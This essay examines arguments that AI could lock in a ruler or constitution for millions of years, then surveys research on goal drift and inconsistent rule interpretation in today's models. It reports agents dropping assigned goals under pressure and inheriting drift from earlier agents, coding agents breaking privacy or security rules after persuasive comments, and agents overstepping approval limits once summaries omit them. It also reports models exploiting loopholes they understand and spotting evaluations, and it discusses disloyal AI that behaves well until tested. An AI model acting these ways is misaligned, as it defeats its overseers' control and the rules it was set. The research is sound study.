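Users also depend on states when the software fails them. In March 2023 a thief drained $197 million from Euler, a lending system that had no quick way to stop him. He returned the money after Euler's team negotiated with him and threatened legal action. Digital dollars depend even more on ordinary institutions, because a company issues them and can freeze them. In January 2026 Tether, the largest issuer, froze $182 million in accounts linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

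A US court later considered an argument close to the one in the DAO letter. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading system, by driving up the price of a token and borrowing against it. He said he had only used the system as its designers built it. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In May 2025 the judge threw out the verdict, partly because prosecutors had tried most of the case in the wrong place and partly because they had not proved that he told Mango anything false. Eisenberg had supplied the collateral that the software required, but it was a judge who decided that this was a defence, and he did so under US law rather than Mango's own rules.

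## The argument that AI could make either form last for millions of years

Advanced AI could do the policing that blockchain software can't. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, first posted in 2022, that an institution staffed by AI could therefore pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this will become feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to try it. The argument requires AI that matches people at every task, but not AI that surpasses them. They acknowledge that AI stable enough for this might arrive some time after the first AGI.

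### From saved minds to a secure world government

An institution needs a record of its goals to last, but a written record leaves out most of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never saw. Finnveden and colleagues propose saving a whole mind instead. An AGI could spend a long time learning what the founders wanted and discussing difficult cases with them, and the founders could then store a copy of it. If scientists learn to reproduce a human brain in a computer, the founders could store copies of themselves. Later officials could ask the stored mind any new question. For example, if a town council banned vehicles from a park, a saved copy of the council could rule centuries later on whether the ban covers toy cars, though H. L. A. Hart would have called that a new decision.

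The stored mind can be kept unchanged mostly by copying. A computer can store several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In an online exchange, the economist Philip Trammell asked Finnveden and colleagues how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden assumed a daily reset and a typical failure rate for computer memory, about 1.5 errors a day per 100 billion bits.

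| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only 0.4% of bits have never failed |
| 3 | A million or more bits are wrong |
| 5 | 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

With five copies, an error survives only if three of them fail on the same day. Fires and earthquakes can destroy every copy in a building at once, so the data must also be stored at several sites. Finnveden supposed that five sites each had a 0.1% chance per day of losing their data and could replace it within a day. The chance of all five failing together at any point in a billion years would then be 0.04%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original space. Trammell wondered whether using that much space would weaken a civilization that had competitors. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the decision-makers, would need so much protection.

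These figures assume that failures are independent, which is reasonable for cosmic rays and local earthquakes. But a saboteur can attack all five sites on the same day, just as leaders who face the same crisis may all change sides at once. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could still erase everything.

Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its civilization for good. That is 1 in a million per year, which is higher than the 1 in 1.4 million that a half-life of a million years allows. So the argument works only if an AI civilization would be sturdier than ours. They give a good reason to expect this. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops. Machines with nuclear power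 or enough stored energy could keep running through several dark years, and biological diseases would not infect them.

Human enemies, especially a ruler's own insiders, have been a much greater danger to regimes than asteroids. If AI systems that shared the institution's goals ran the army, the police and the power stations, there would be no human insiders in those roles to betray it. Everyone else would be too weak to rebel, because the institution could build as many loyal AI systems as it needed and could watch the whole population.

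Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of using AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with about the computing power of a human brain rented for roughly $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. At the slowest rate of decline they cite, sixfold per decade, the price would fall to about $2,400 a year after twenty years. They don't think such close surveillance would be necessary, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving for regions of space it didn't control.

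The table matches each past source of instability with the part of the argument that is meant to remove it.

| What ended or changed past orders | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztecs | One institution dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | Successors see things differently | Stored minds that don't age |
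| Inventions that favour new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn, and eventually nothing major left to invent |
| Insiders | Coups | AI staff |
| Popular revolt | Revolutions | Surveillance and overwhelming force |

Every row except the first and third depends on AI systems that have the right goals and keep them. Nobody has solved the first part, which AI researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that a lasting institution would face a fairly easy version of it. The institution could use AI no cleverer than people, and because it could forbid everyone else's AI, it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The AI's values would also only need to be close to the founders' values, since the alternative is human successors who may not share them at all.

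They call the steps on storage and on preventing disruption solid, but the step on alignment and drift "somewhat less certain". They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about an order that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing altogether. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, which could create a very durable agent-based order with a ruler nobody chose.

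Rulers with AI staff would also no longer need their people's work or taxes, and that need is the main protection people now have against their rulers. From then on, a rule could bind those at the top only if somebody had built it into the AI.

### Three recipes

William MacAskill's Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how to build such orders, beginning with one based on a constitution. A dominant country, alliance or world government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the single goal of enforcing it. The AGI either runs the country itself or settles disputes for military and police AI systems that also obey the constitution. The founders keep copies of its weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned, in several places. As the working systems learn and change, the original AGI is reloaded to check whether they still follow the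 constitution. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

An AGI judge would have no career to advance and no family to threaten. It would have no term of office, so no member state could shut down the court by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body. It could also deal with loopholes by considering a rule's purpose. For example, a judge that knew England's window tax was meant to fall on wealth could keep taxing a rich man who had bricked up his windows. But people could then no longer rely on a rule's wording to know what was allowed.

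Two countries could use a similar method to enforce a treaty. Each would have to verify that every military and police AI in the other country was built to uphold it. MacAskill thinks this will be possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its weights. Estonia could leave the mine ban by giving six months' notice, but if a government bound in this way tried to leave, its own army would refuse to help. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rivals who don't trust each other's promises could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems that have the compromise as their goal, and give those systems the weapons to enforce it. The obvious way to evade the treaty is to hide a force from the inspectors.

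The third recipe is an undying ruler, such as the uploaded Stalin whose copies fill every important post. There would be no succession and no disagreement among top officials. But Finnveden and colleagues doubt that copied humans would make good staff, because people are partly selfish. Each copy of Stalin would want to rule, and each would know how ruthlessly the others treated rivals. A single undying ruler served by purpose-built AI would avoid this problem. He could also design the people he ruled. MacAskill thinks that a future dictator's subjects would probably support him sincerely because he would have created them to do so, and in that case he wouldn't need to watch them.

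| | Constitution | Treaty | Undying ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Stops bribes and threats, but whoever can retrain the AI can capture it | Requires tampering in both countries or a secret force | Ends coups by human staff, though copies may fight |
| Reinterpretation | Prevented where the original has a clear answer | The same, if both countries accept one interpreter | He can change his mind |
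| Loopholes | The AI can judge by purpose, but its reasoning may have flaws | Remain for anything the treaty doesn't cover | He can close them as soon as he notices |
| Drift in enforcement | Mostly prevented by checks against the original | Mostly prevented while inspection works | Hard to define, since he sets the standard |

### Measuring against the original

Checking against a stored original keeps errors from building up. Suppose a carpenter cuts 100 planks to the same length, and each cut is off by about a millimetre, as likely too long as too short. If he measures each plank against the one before it, the errors add up but partly cancel, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of cuts, and the hundredth plank is off by about 10 millimetres. If he measures every plank against the first, the hundredth is off by about 1 millimetre, the same as the second.

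The difference is greater if his saw always cuts a millimetre too long. The hundredth plank is then 100 millimetres too long if he measures each plank against the last, but only 1 millimetre too long if he measures each against the original. Judges who follow precedent mostly work the first way, since each ruling can be a small and reasonable step from the last. A judge that starts each case from the stored original will still make mistakes, but it won't add them to earlier ones.

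Some tasks don't allow a fresh start. For example, an engineer who has spent a year on a design needs to remember that work to continue. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies with less experience could supervise such a worker and approve each new idea. They admit that these supervisors might not be able to judge every decision, but think the supervisors could prevent disasters.

The institution could also let several copies with slightly different experience decide each question by majority vote. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But copies of one mind are likely to make the same mistakes. If one case in a hundred involves an argument that misleads all of them, the error rate can't fall below 1%, however many copies vote.

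Tests would have a similar gap. A disloyal AI might behave well until it saw something that no tester could have faked, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has factorized. Finnveden and colleagues would keep the AI under supervision whenever such an input appeared, and would use tools that show what it is thinking. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually have them. They also warn that resetting and testing AI systems in this way might seriously wrong them if they have moral standing, a concern that might not stop an unscrupulous ruler.

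The stored mind also preserves its makers' mistakes. MacAskill made a related point in an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, arguing that making today's best guesses permanent could lock in errors that nobody can see yet.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A new order wouldn't need all these safeguards from the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably keep power for ten years. During those years they find ways to secure their power for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

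After 17 such periods the government would be 1.3 million years old. Whether it lasts that long depends on the risk in each period. The table uses an invented risk of 5% in the first decade. In one case the risk stays at 5% in every later period, and in the other it halves each period.

| Period | Length in years | Years since the start | Survival if the risk stays at 5% | Survival if the risk halves |
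|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 160 | 310 | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 655,360 | 1,310,710 | 42% | 90% |

If the risk is a constant 5% per period, the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each period, the chance of survival never drops below 90%, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades.

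Even keeping the risk at a constant 5% per period is hard, because the periods keep getting longer. The yearly risk has to fall from about 0.5% in the first decade to about 1 in 13 million in the seventeenth period. No known type of order has come close to such a decline, and the yearly risk to national constitutions has fallen only slowly with age. If escape velocity is possible, the new technology has to provide nearly all of the reduction in risk.

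Leaders may have ordinary reasons to start building a long-lasting regime. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could speed up technology and politics so much that human rulers would face many upheavals in a single year. Just to stay in office for life, they might have to set up central enforcement and constant vetting of AI systems. Once these were in place, extending their reign much further might take little more effort. They also wouldn't have to decide at the start what they wanted to preserve.

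The process is easiest to picture for a ruler, whose motive stays the same while his power grows. MacAskill suggests that it could also work for rules. If delegates from every country had a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, they could adopt a temporary one that lasted a year, then negotiate another. Jacob Watts, a reader, commented that the two cases differ because the delegates' aims could change as they deliberated, so there is less reason to expect each step to lead to a longer one. He added that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions would gradually lock the world in.

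The Forethought essay suggests that the American founders may already have reached escape velocity. Their constitution has preserved some of their values for more than two centuries, and if the United States leads in AI, its institutions might preserve those values for much longer. But it took a civil war to keep the country together in the 1860s, so its survival so far doesn't show that its risk of collapse has fallen smoothly.

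### Whether ruler and rules still differ

A single AI that enforced a constitution would resemble a dictator, because it would have the final word on what the text means, command the police and the army, and be impossible to outvote. It would differ in what its makers trained it to pursue. A dictator can repeal a law he finds foolish, but an AI whose only goal is to enforce the constitution would enforce its foolish clauses too, as a conscientious judge does.

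The stored original works like the scoring rule in Hart's cricket match, since someone can use it to show that a working AI has departed from the constitution. But nobody would have the authority to rule that the original itself was wrong. If training left it with a slightly mistaken idea of what counts as a "cruel" punishment, error correction would preserve that mistake for as long as it preserved everything else. Citizens might read the text better than the AI did, but they could not enforce their reading, so the stored mind would in effect replace the text as the constitution.

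Final authority then belongs to whoever can retrain or replace that mind. If a governing board can, the board rules, and the constitution lasts only while it suits the board. If nobody can, the order is about as close as possible to pure rule by text, but nobody can repair it. The founders might require, for example, twenty key-holders in different countries to agree to any change. That would bring back the danger of collusion, and of thieves taking over the key-holders' devices, as they did at Radiant Capital.

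An undying ruler could also end up under fixed rules. If he fears that he will grow soft, he could order his AI police to obey a copy of his mind, saved in his first year in power, whenever it disagrees with him. The copy would then serve as a constitution. But it would bind him only if he couldn't cancel the order, and in that case he would no longer be the ruler.

The two forms therefore still differ in who can change the stored mind and in whether that mind must follow a text that other people can read. Two hostile countries could both study a public treaty before building AI to enforce it, but neither would hand its army to the other's leader. An order based on rules could thus form without either side winning a war. Once either kind of order exists, the same copying, resetting and policing would preserve a ruler's wishes just as well as a constitution, so the argument for million-year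 stability gives neither form much advantage in durability.

### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson thinks immortality has much less effect on values than MacAskill supposes. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he points out that firms, clubs and cities can last indefinitely and still change their values, and that software does too. He doubts that an AGI will keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning can't change them. Jim Buhler asked Finnveden and colleagues about the same assumption. Finnveden replied that he had mostly been imagining minds like ours, in which values are mixed up with everything else. If values were in a separate file, he said, it would be enough to store that file safely, and most of the discussion of drift would be unnecessary.

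For minds of that kind, resets and supervision can only limit how long an AI with altered values stays in charge, because they can't prevent learning from altering values. That may be enough if each AI's values change rarely and in different directions, but it fails if the facts every AI needs to learn for its job push all their values in the same direction.

Hanson also doubts the assumption of dominance, because he thinks MacAskill's account depends on one AI system rapidly outgrowing the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely. The Forethought essay answers that a country or alliance could also turn a small lead into a decisive one. It adds that several powers could hold their positions for ever if defence became much easier than attack. This would make the balance of power permanent without creating a singleton.

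A stored original may also fail to settle a new question. In 1791, Congress voted to set up a national bank. Madison and Hamilton had both signed the Constitution less than four years earlier, but Madison argued that it gave Congress no power to create the bank, and Hamilton argued that it did. As president in 1816, Madison signed the charter of a second national bank. Consulting stored copies of both men would not have settled the matter, and Madison's answer would have depended on the year his copy was made.

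The harder cases involve things the founders never imagined. Suppose a constitution requires democratic decisions, and people later learn to copy their minds. Someone has to tell the stored judge about copying before it can say whether each copy gets a vote, and its answer may depend on how the briefing presents the question. It may say yes if the briefing treats the question as one of equality, since a copy thinks and feels like anyone else, but no if the briefing begins with a man who made a million copies of himself just before an election.

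Finnveden and colleagues would run many copies of the judge, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and let the copies discuss the case and criticise the summaries. They expect this to remove much, but perhaps not all, of the arbitrariness. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was poor but clearly not disastrous, and keep its AI systems away from the subject in future.

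An institution that took this caution to its limit would forbid philosophy, then new technology, and finally any change that might raise a question its founders had not considered. The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on the paper by Finnveden and colleagues, doubted that even this would work. He imagined a civilization that has fixed its goal as the greatest possible happiness. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is false, but it exploits a flaw in the way all the civilization's AI systems reason, so they adopt the design and get something else. A check against the stored original would miss the mistake if the original had the same flaw, and rewording the constitution would not help, because the flaw is in how the systems reason.

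Finnveden broadly agreed that any civilization that goes on thinking about its values runs this risk. A civilization that refused to do so could limit the risk by giving most AI systems narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering, and allowing none to do anything that resembled ethics, though he added that this seemed a bad idea. Dai replied that engineering and philosophy are hard to separate, because people have to decide how to use a new technology safely. He also thought that if the only way to lock in a set of values threw away 99% of what the future could be worth, that loss would matter more than the fact that lock-in was possible.

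Stagnation mostly helps an order last. An institution that never left Earth would eventually die with it, but the Sun will not make the planet uninhabitable for about another billion years. Stagnation limits which values could survive, though. Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions that think hard about ethics might reach similar conclusions. If so, only those that refused such thinking could preserve whatever values they started with.

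Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* raises a different worry, that systems without competition decay. Large programs become harder to change as programmers add features, because each new part depends on the others, and their owners eventually start again from scratch. Legal systems grow tangled in the same way, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as Justinian did with Roman law. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with only a few firms innovate less. Today new firms and states replace decayed ones, but a world government would have no rival to replace it. Hanson later cited a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that found premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. If a world government followed that pattern, its risk would rise with time and it could never reach escape velocity.

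Reloading the stored original only partly solves the problem, because it removes the clutter the AI has accumulated but not the clutter outside it. A bank could reinstall its software from 1990 perfectly and find that it no longer worked with anything built since. An institution could avoid this only by also preventing its surroundings from changing, which again means stagnation.

Decay also threatens a government's survival less when it has no rivals. A world government that governed badly might carry on, as the zombie organizations do, and would be in danger only if the decay reached the systems that monitor for rebellion and check the AI staff. Hanson asks whether a world government could prevent rot by staying very simple, with parts that hardly depend on one another, but he doesn't answer the question.

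## What tests of present AI systems show about drift and interpretation

The case for million-year stability depends on AI systems keeping their goals and reading a text the same way every time. Researchers test both abilities in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Keeping a goal matters most for an AI ruler and its staff, and consistent reading matters most for an AI that enforces a constitution. The tests cover hours or days of work, so they can reveal weaknesses in today's systems but can't show how any system would behave over centuries.

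### Pressure to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put AI agents, which are language models that can act through software, in charge of buying and selling stocks for a fictional investment firm. Each agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step of the simulation stood for three months. The agent received emails from unhappy investors and news of competitors doing well with the opposite approach. If it changed course, it received articles praising the change. No message ordered it to change its goal.

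The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of the budget the agent put into stocks that suited its goal than it did in a run without pressure. When the instructions simply stated the goal, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one reduced drift in every model. The emails caused the most drift when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher profits would help a pension fund.

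In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the firm reached a target and then switch to cutting emissions. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though it sometimes kept a few it should have sold. The other models also did worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones, much as a government might stop passing bad laws but leave the old ones in force.

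Even 240 runs without a failure prove little about long periods. An agent that failed in 1.2% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 240. If each run stood for a day's work, that agent would have a half-life of 57 days. To rule out a yearly risk above 1 in 1.4 million with the same confidence, testers would need more than four million years of work without a failure. They could run a million copies for four years, but that would not test them on the inventions or arguments of later centuries.

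Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the history of chasing profit with an equally long stretch of one repeated symbol, most agents drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with gibberish, drift grew with the number of gibberish replies. The agents seemed to be copying their recent behaviour, but this explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

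Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. When they reasoned at length before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered, and GPT-5 mini needed explicit instructions to reinvest existing holdings as well.

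An institution could therefore replace every AI official with a fresh copy and still pass on the old officials' drift through the case files. A stored original would be a better check if it judged each case without seeing the working copy's history.

Menon and colleagues found less inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that resisted this pressure followed its instructions, though most people would have preferred it to drift.

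Coding agents tend to drift towards values they acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on twelve programming tasks, with a rule to follow throughout. One rule told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier security check, while comments in the code urged it to repeat the check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it mostly followed the rule. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, broke a rule that protected privacy. It exported personal records without anonymizing them after comments argued that complete records were more useful.

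No one with authority over the agent wrote the comments. If an AI enforcer of a constitution behaved like these models, the clauses that conflicted with its training would weaken first, and anyone who could present it with an argument could speed this up. However, the researchers tested only three models, on small codebases with deliberately stark choices.

### Remembering the goal and losing the limits

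In ordinary work, the newest models rarely lose track of what they are doing. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, had agents build video games from scratch, which took several hours and around a thousand model calls per game. They divided the log of each build into quarters, sampled steps from each, and had another language model judge whether each step still served the task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, between 96% and 100% of the sampled steps did. The few lapses were mostly violations of rules about how to work, such as starting to write code when told only to plan. Without these lapses, Kimi K3's share rises from 96.1% to 99.3%. Nobody was trying to push these agents off course, so the result doesn't show how they would behave under pressure.

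An agent can also keep its goal but forget the limits on pursuing it. A model can take in only so much text at once, so long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that had to restore a broken service and could return to an earlier version only with the release manager's approval. Agents never overstepped such limits when the summaries kept them, but did so 87% of the time when the summaries left them out. In the example, restoring the missing limit prevented the breach.

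If an AI enforced a constitution, a person who controlled the summaries could quietly capture the institution by leaving out one clause, without retraining the AI or changing the text. The AI would go on sincerely pursuing the institution's goals without that clause.

Some failures in long runs are sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's memory was. An order that relied on such a system might look healthy until shortly before it failed, like the monarchy whose elite suddenly changes its mind about reform.

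An agent's manner can change too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions, most of them in software engineering, and used one long session to test 23 models. They copied the session at different points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh conversation, the models tend to say they have no preferences. After the long session, 17 of the 23 had moved noticeably away from that style. The change often appeared early and stayed about the same, and summarizing the history didn't reliably reverse it. A short reminder of how the assistant should behave restored the original style in nearly all the models measured, though other inserted text may have had a similar effect. These tests measured style more than goals, but they suggest some drift is easy to correct if somebody is checking for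 it.

Researchers don't yet agree on a standard for detecting drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no general criterion for goal drift and still struggle to separate it from reasonable adaptation. On the largest jobs in the game-building study, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps that followed its original plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter, yet all the sampled steps still served the goal. Most of the departures came from changes approved after the agent had made its plan, so someone who had only the original plan would have called them drift.

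### One text, several readings

In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model learns partly from judgments about which answers better follow a written list of principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models agree about what such principles require. The study turned the principles Anthropic published in 2023 into 56 rules and asked five openly available models whether answers in real conversations complied with them.

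For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in more than 85% of conversations for two rules, one requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" and the other about equal treatment. The models mostly favoured broad readings, but to different degrees and not for every rule.

Two remedies reduced disagreement over how to read a rule. The first was to tell all five models to use the same principle of interpretation, of the kind courts have long used, such as reading a law narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. This usually made the models agree more, although for some rules only a few of the principles helped. The second was to rewrite the rules, using a program that proposed small changes and kept the versions on which twelve different ways of reading the rule came closest to agreement.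 In the table, disagreement ranges from 0, when every reading gives the same verdict, to 1, when they split evenly.

| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
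| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Seven people compared each of these versions with the original, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. But the second and third rules went from requiring something to forbidding something. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original second rule, but it clearly satisfies the new one. The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. He and colleagues accept that rewriting a rule to increase agreement doesn't guarantee that it matches what its writers wanted. One model supplied all twelve readings, so different models might disagree more than the scores suggest.

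The language of a rule can also affect how consistently models apply it. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares how models judge Korean support conversations when the same rule is in Korean or in English. Agreement between models from different companies was 0.55 with the Korean rule and 0.71 with the English one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the models to write out their reasons before giving a verdict raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.78. In 36 cases where a client described an exception only indirectly, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model. Many treaties have several equally authoritative language versions, so a global order might need to choose one for its AI judges.

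Rewording the question can also change the answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 model judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. Agreement fell on all four types of task, even after allowing for how often the judges contradicted themselves when the wording stayed the same. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on whether the ordinary meaning of a legal term covers a particular case. Asking two versions of Llama to agree or disagree with a negative statement instead of a positive one moved their share of "covered" verdicts by 44 and 46 percentage points. The paper warns of "prompt shopping", or rewording a question until it gets the desired answer. Lawyers already look for sympathetic judges, and with an AI judge they could more easily look for favorable wording.

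Combining several models would help only partly. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models repeatedly on 500 legal questions and found that they contradicted themselves on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of them. If these failures had been independent, all three models would have been unstable on about 11 or 12 questions, but they were unstable on 24. Most of the unstable answers were peculiar to one model, so another could often catch them, but some questions were hard for all three.

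Models are far steadier on questions with a clear answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) covers the American law school entrance exam, which tests reasoning and reading with multiple-choice questions that each have one correct answer. Leading models scored between 97% and 99% whether they were given no special instructions, asked to act as an expert or told to answer in a fixed format. The exam's writers try to remove ambiguous questions. Drafters can't remove ambiguity from a constitution in the same way, because of the open texture that H. L. A. Hart described.

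### Loopholes that a model understands

An AI judge could close loopholes by considering what a rule is for, but a model that understands a rule's purpose doesn't always respect it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tests how models act when their own goal conflicts with a user's ambiguous request. In one set of tests, the user asked the model to give away some objects. The large models all identified what the user meant in a multiple-choice question, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B gave away only one object, regardless of their budget or the price. Some other models gave more as their budgets grew.

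The smaller Qwen models were more generous than the larger ones, so stronger models may be more inclined to use loopholes. That trend comes from simple scenarios and a few families of models, and not every strong model followed it. But the experiment does show that the ability to see a loophole is separate from the willingness to use it. An AI that understood that England's window tax was aimed at wealth might still have helped householders brick up their windows to avoid it.

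*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers did not design existing laws for the small decisions of billions of AI agents, which might together learn to evade rules against manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, and it is hard to say how that applies to a machine.

### Agents that would refuse to break the law

Some legal scholars want developers to build obedience to law into AI agents. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed "law-following AI" in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal as requiring an agent to refuse illegal actions even when they would serve the person it works for. The proposal is based on the law governing human agents, such as employees and brokers, who must obey the law whatever their instructions.

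On that model, an agent would act on its own reading of the law, and a court could overrule it afterwards. Human judges would still make the final interpretation, at least while courts remained independent of the agents' owners. But a correction after the act would not help if an AI army had misread the law on coups. The agent could instead refuse to act whenever the law was unclear, but then anyone who could make the law look doubtful could stop it from working.

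Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi applied a similar idea to international agreements. *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes their definition of treaty-following AI as agents that generally follow instructions loyally but refuse to violate "a designated referent treaty text". Before acting, such an agent would reason about whether its plan raised a problem under the treaty and reach a decision. *Mind The Gap* questions whether an AI can really reflect on legal issues this way.

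Both sides' agents would also have to reach the same decision. Suppose two countries equip their armies with different models, and these agree about as often as the ones that judged the Korean conversations. Each army could, in good faith, refuse to do something the other considered lawful, or do something the other considered a breach. The countries could agree on one model, one language and one principle of interpretation, and the experiments suggest that each step would help. Or they could send hard cases to a tribunal, which would need judges and a way to replace them that neither country could block alone.

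### What outsiders can check

A treaty of this kind also requires each side to know what the other's AI has learned to uphold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that many ideal verification methods were not yet technically feasible, but thought that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often make up for this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 methods, arranged in six layers, for checking that large-scale development and use of AI follow agreed rules about models, data and code. One method uses sensors on AI chips to account for the computing they do. The paper also lists open research problems and warns that some checks would miss large systems that a state never made public.

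If these methods work, they could show that a developer used an agreed procedure, but that alone would not show what the finished system will do. He and colleagues suggest that different starting models trained on the same written principles could behave significantly differently because they interpret the principles differently. An inspector could verify every document, dataset and line of code and still not know which interpretation the system had learned.

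Inspectors could also test the system directly, but it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that models had recognized they were under evaluation. So for now, verification is best suited to questions like how many chips a country is using and for what. It can't yet give a government good reason to trust its safety to a rival's AI.

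### Texts that developers keep changing

The texts that present AI systems learn from also change. He and colleagues call Anthropic's first constitution an "ad hoc" list that its developers chose for research. Anthropic later asked about 1,000 American adults to help write one. They submitted more than 1,100 statements, which the organizers had to filter. Some contradicted each other, and one said that AI must protect its own existence no matter what. Anthropic published a set of principles in 2023 and replaced it less than three years later, in January 2026, with a much longer document. OpenAI has revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, several times since first publishing it in 2024.

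The developers have good reason to revise these texts, since they are still learning how models respond to them. Revision leaves final authority with the company, just as the governing board holds it in MacAskill and Hadshar's AGI project.

A revision can also fail to take effect. In another trading test, Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned at length first. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.
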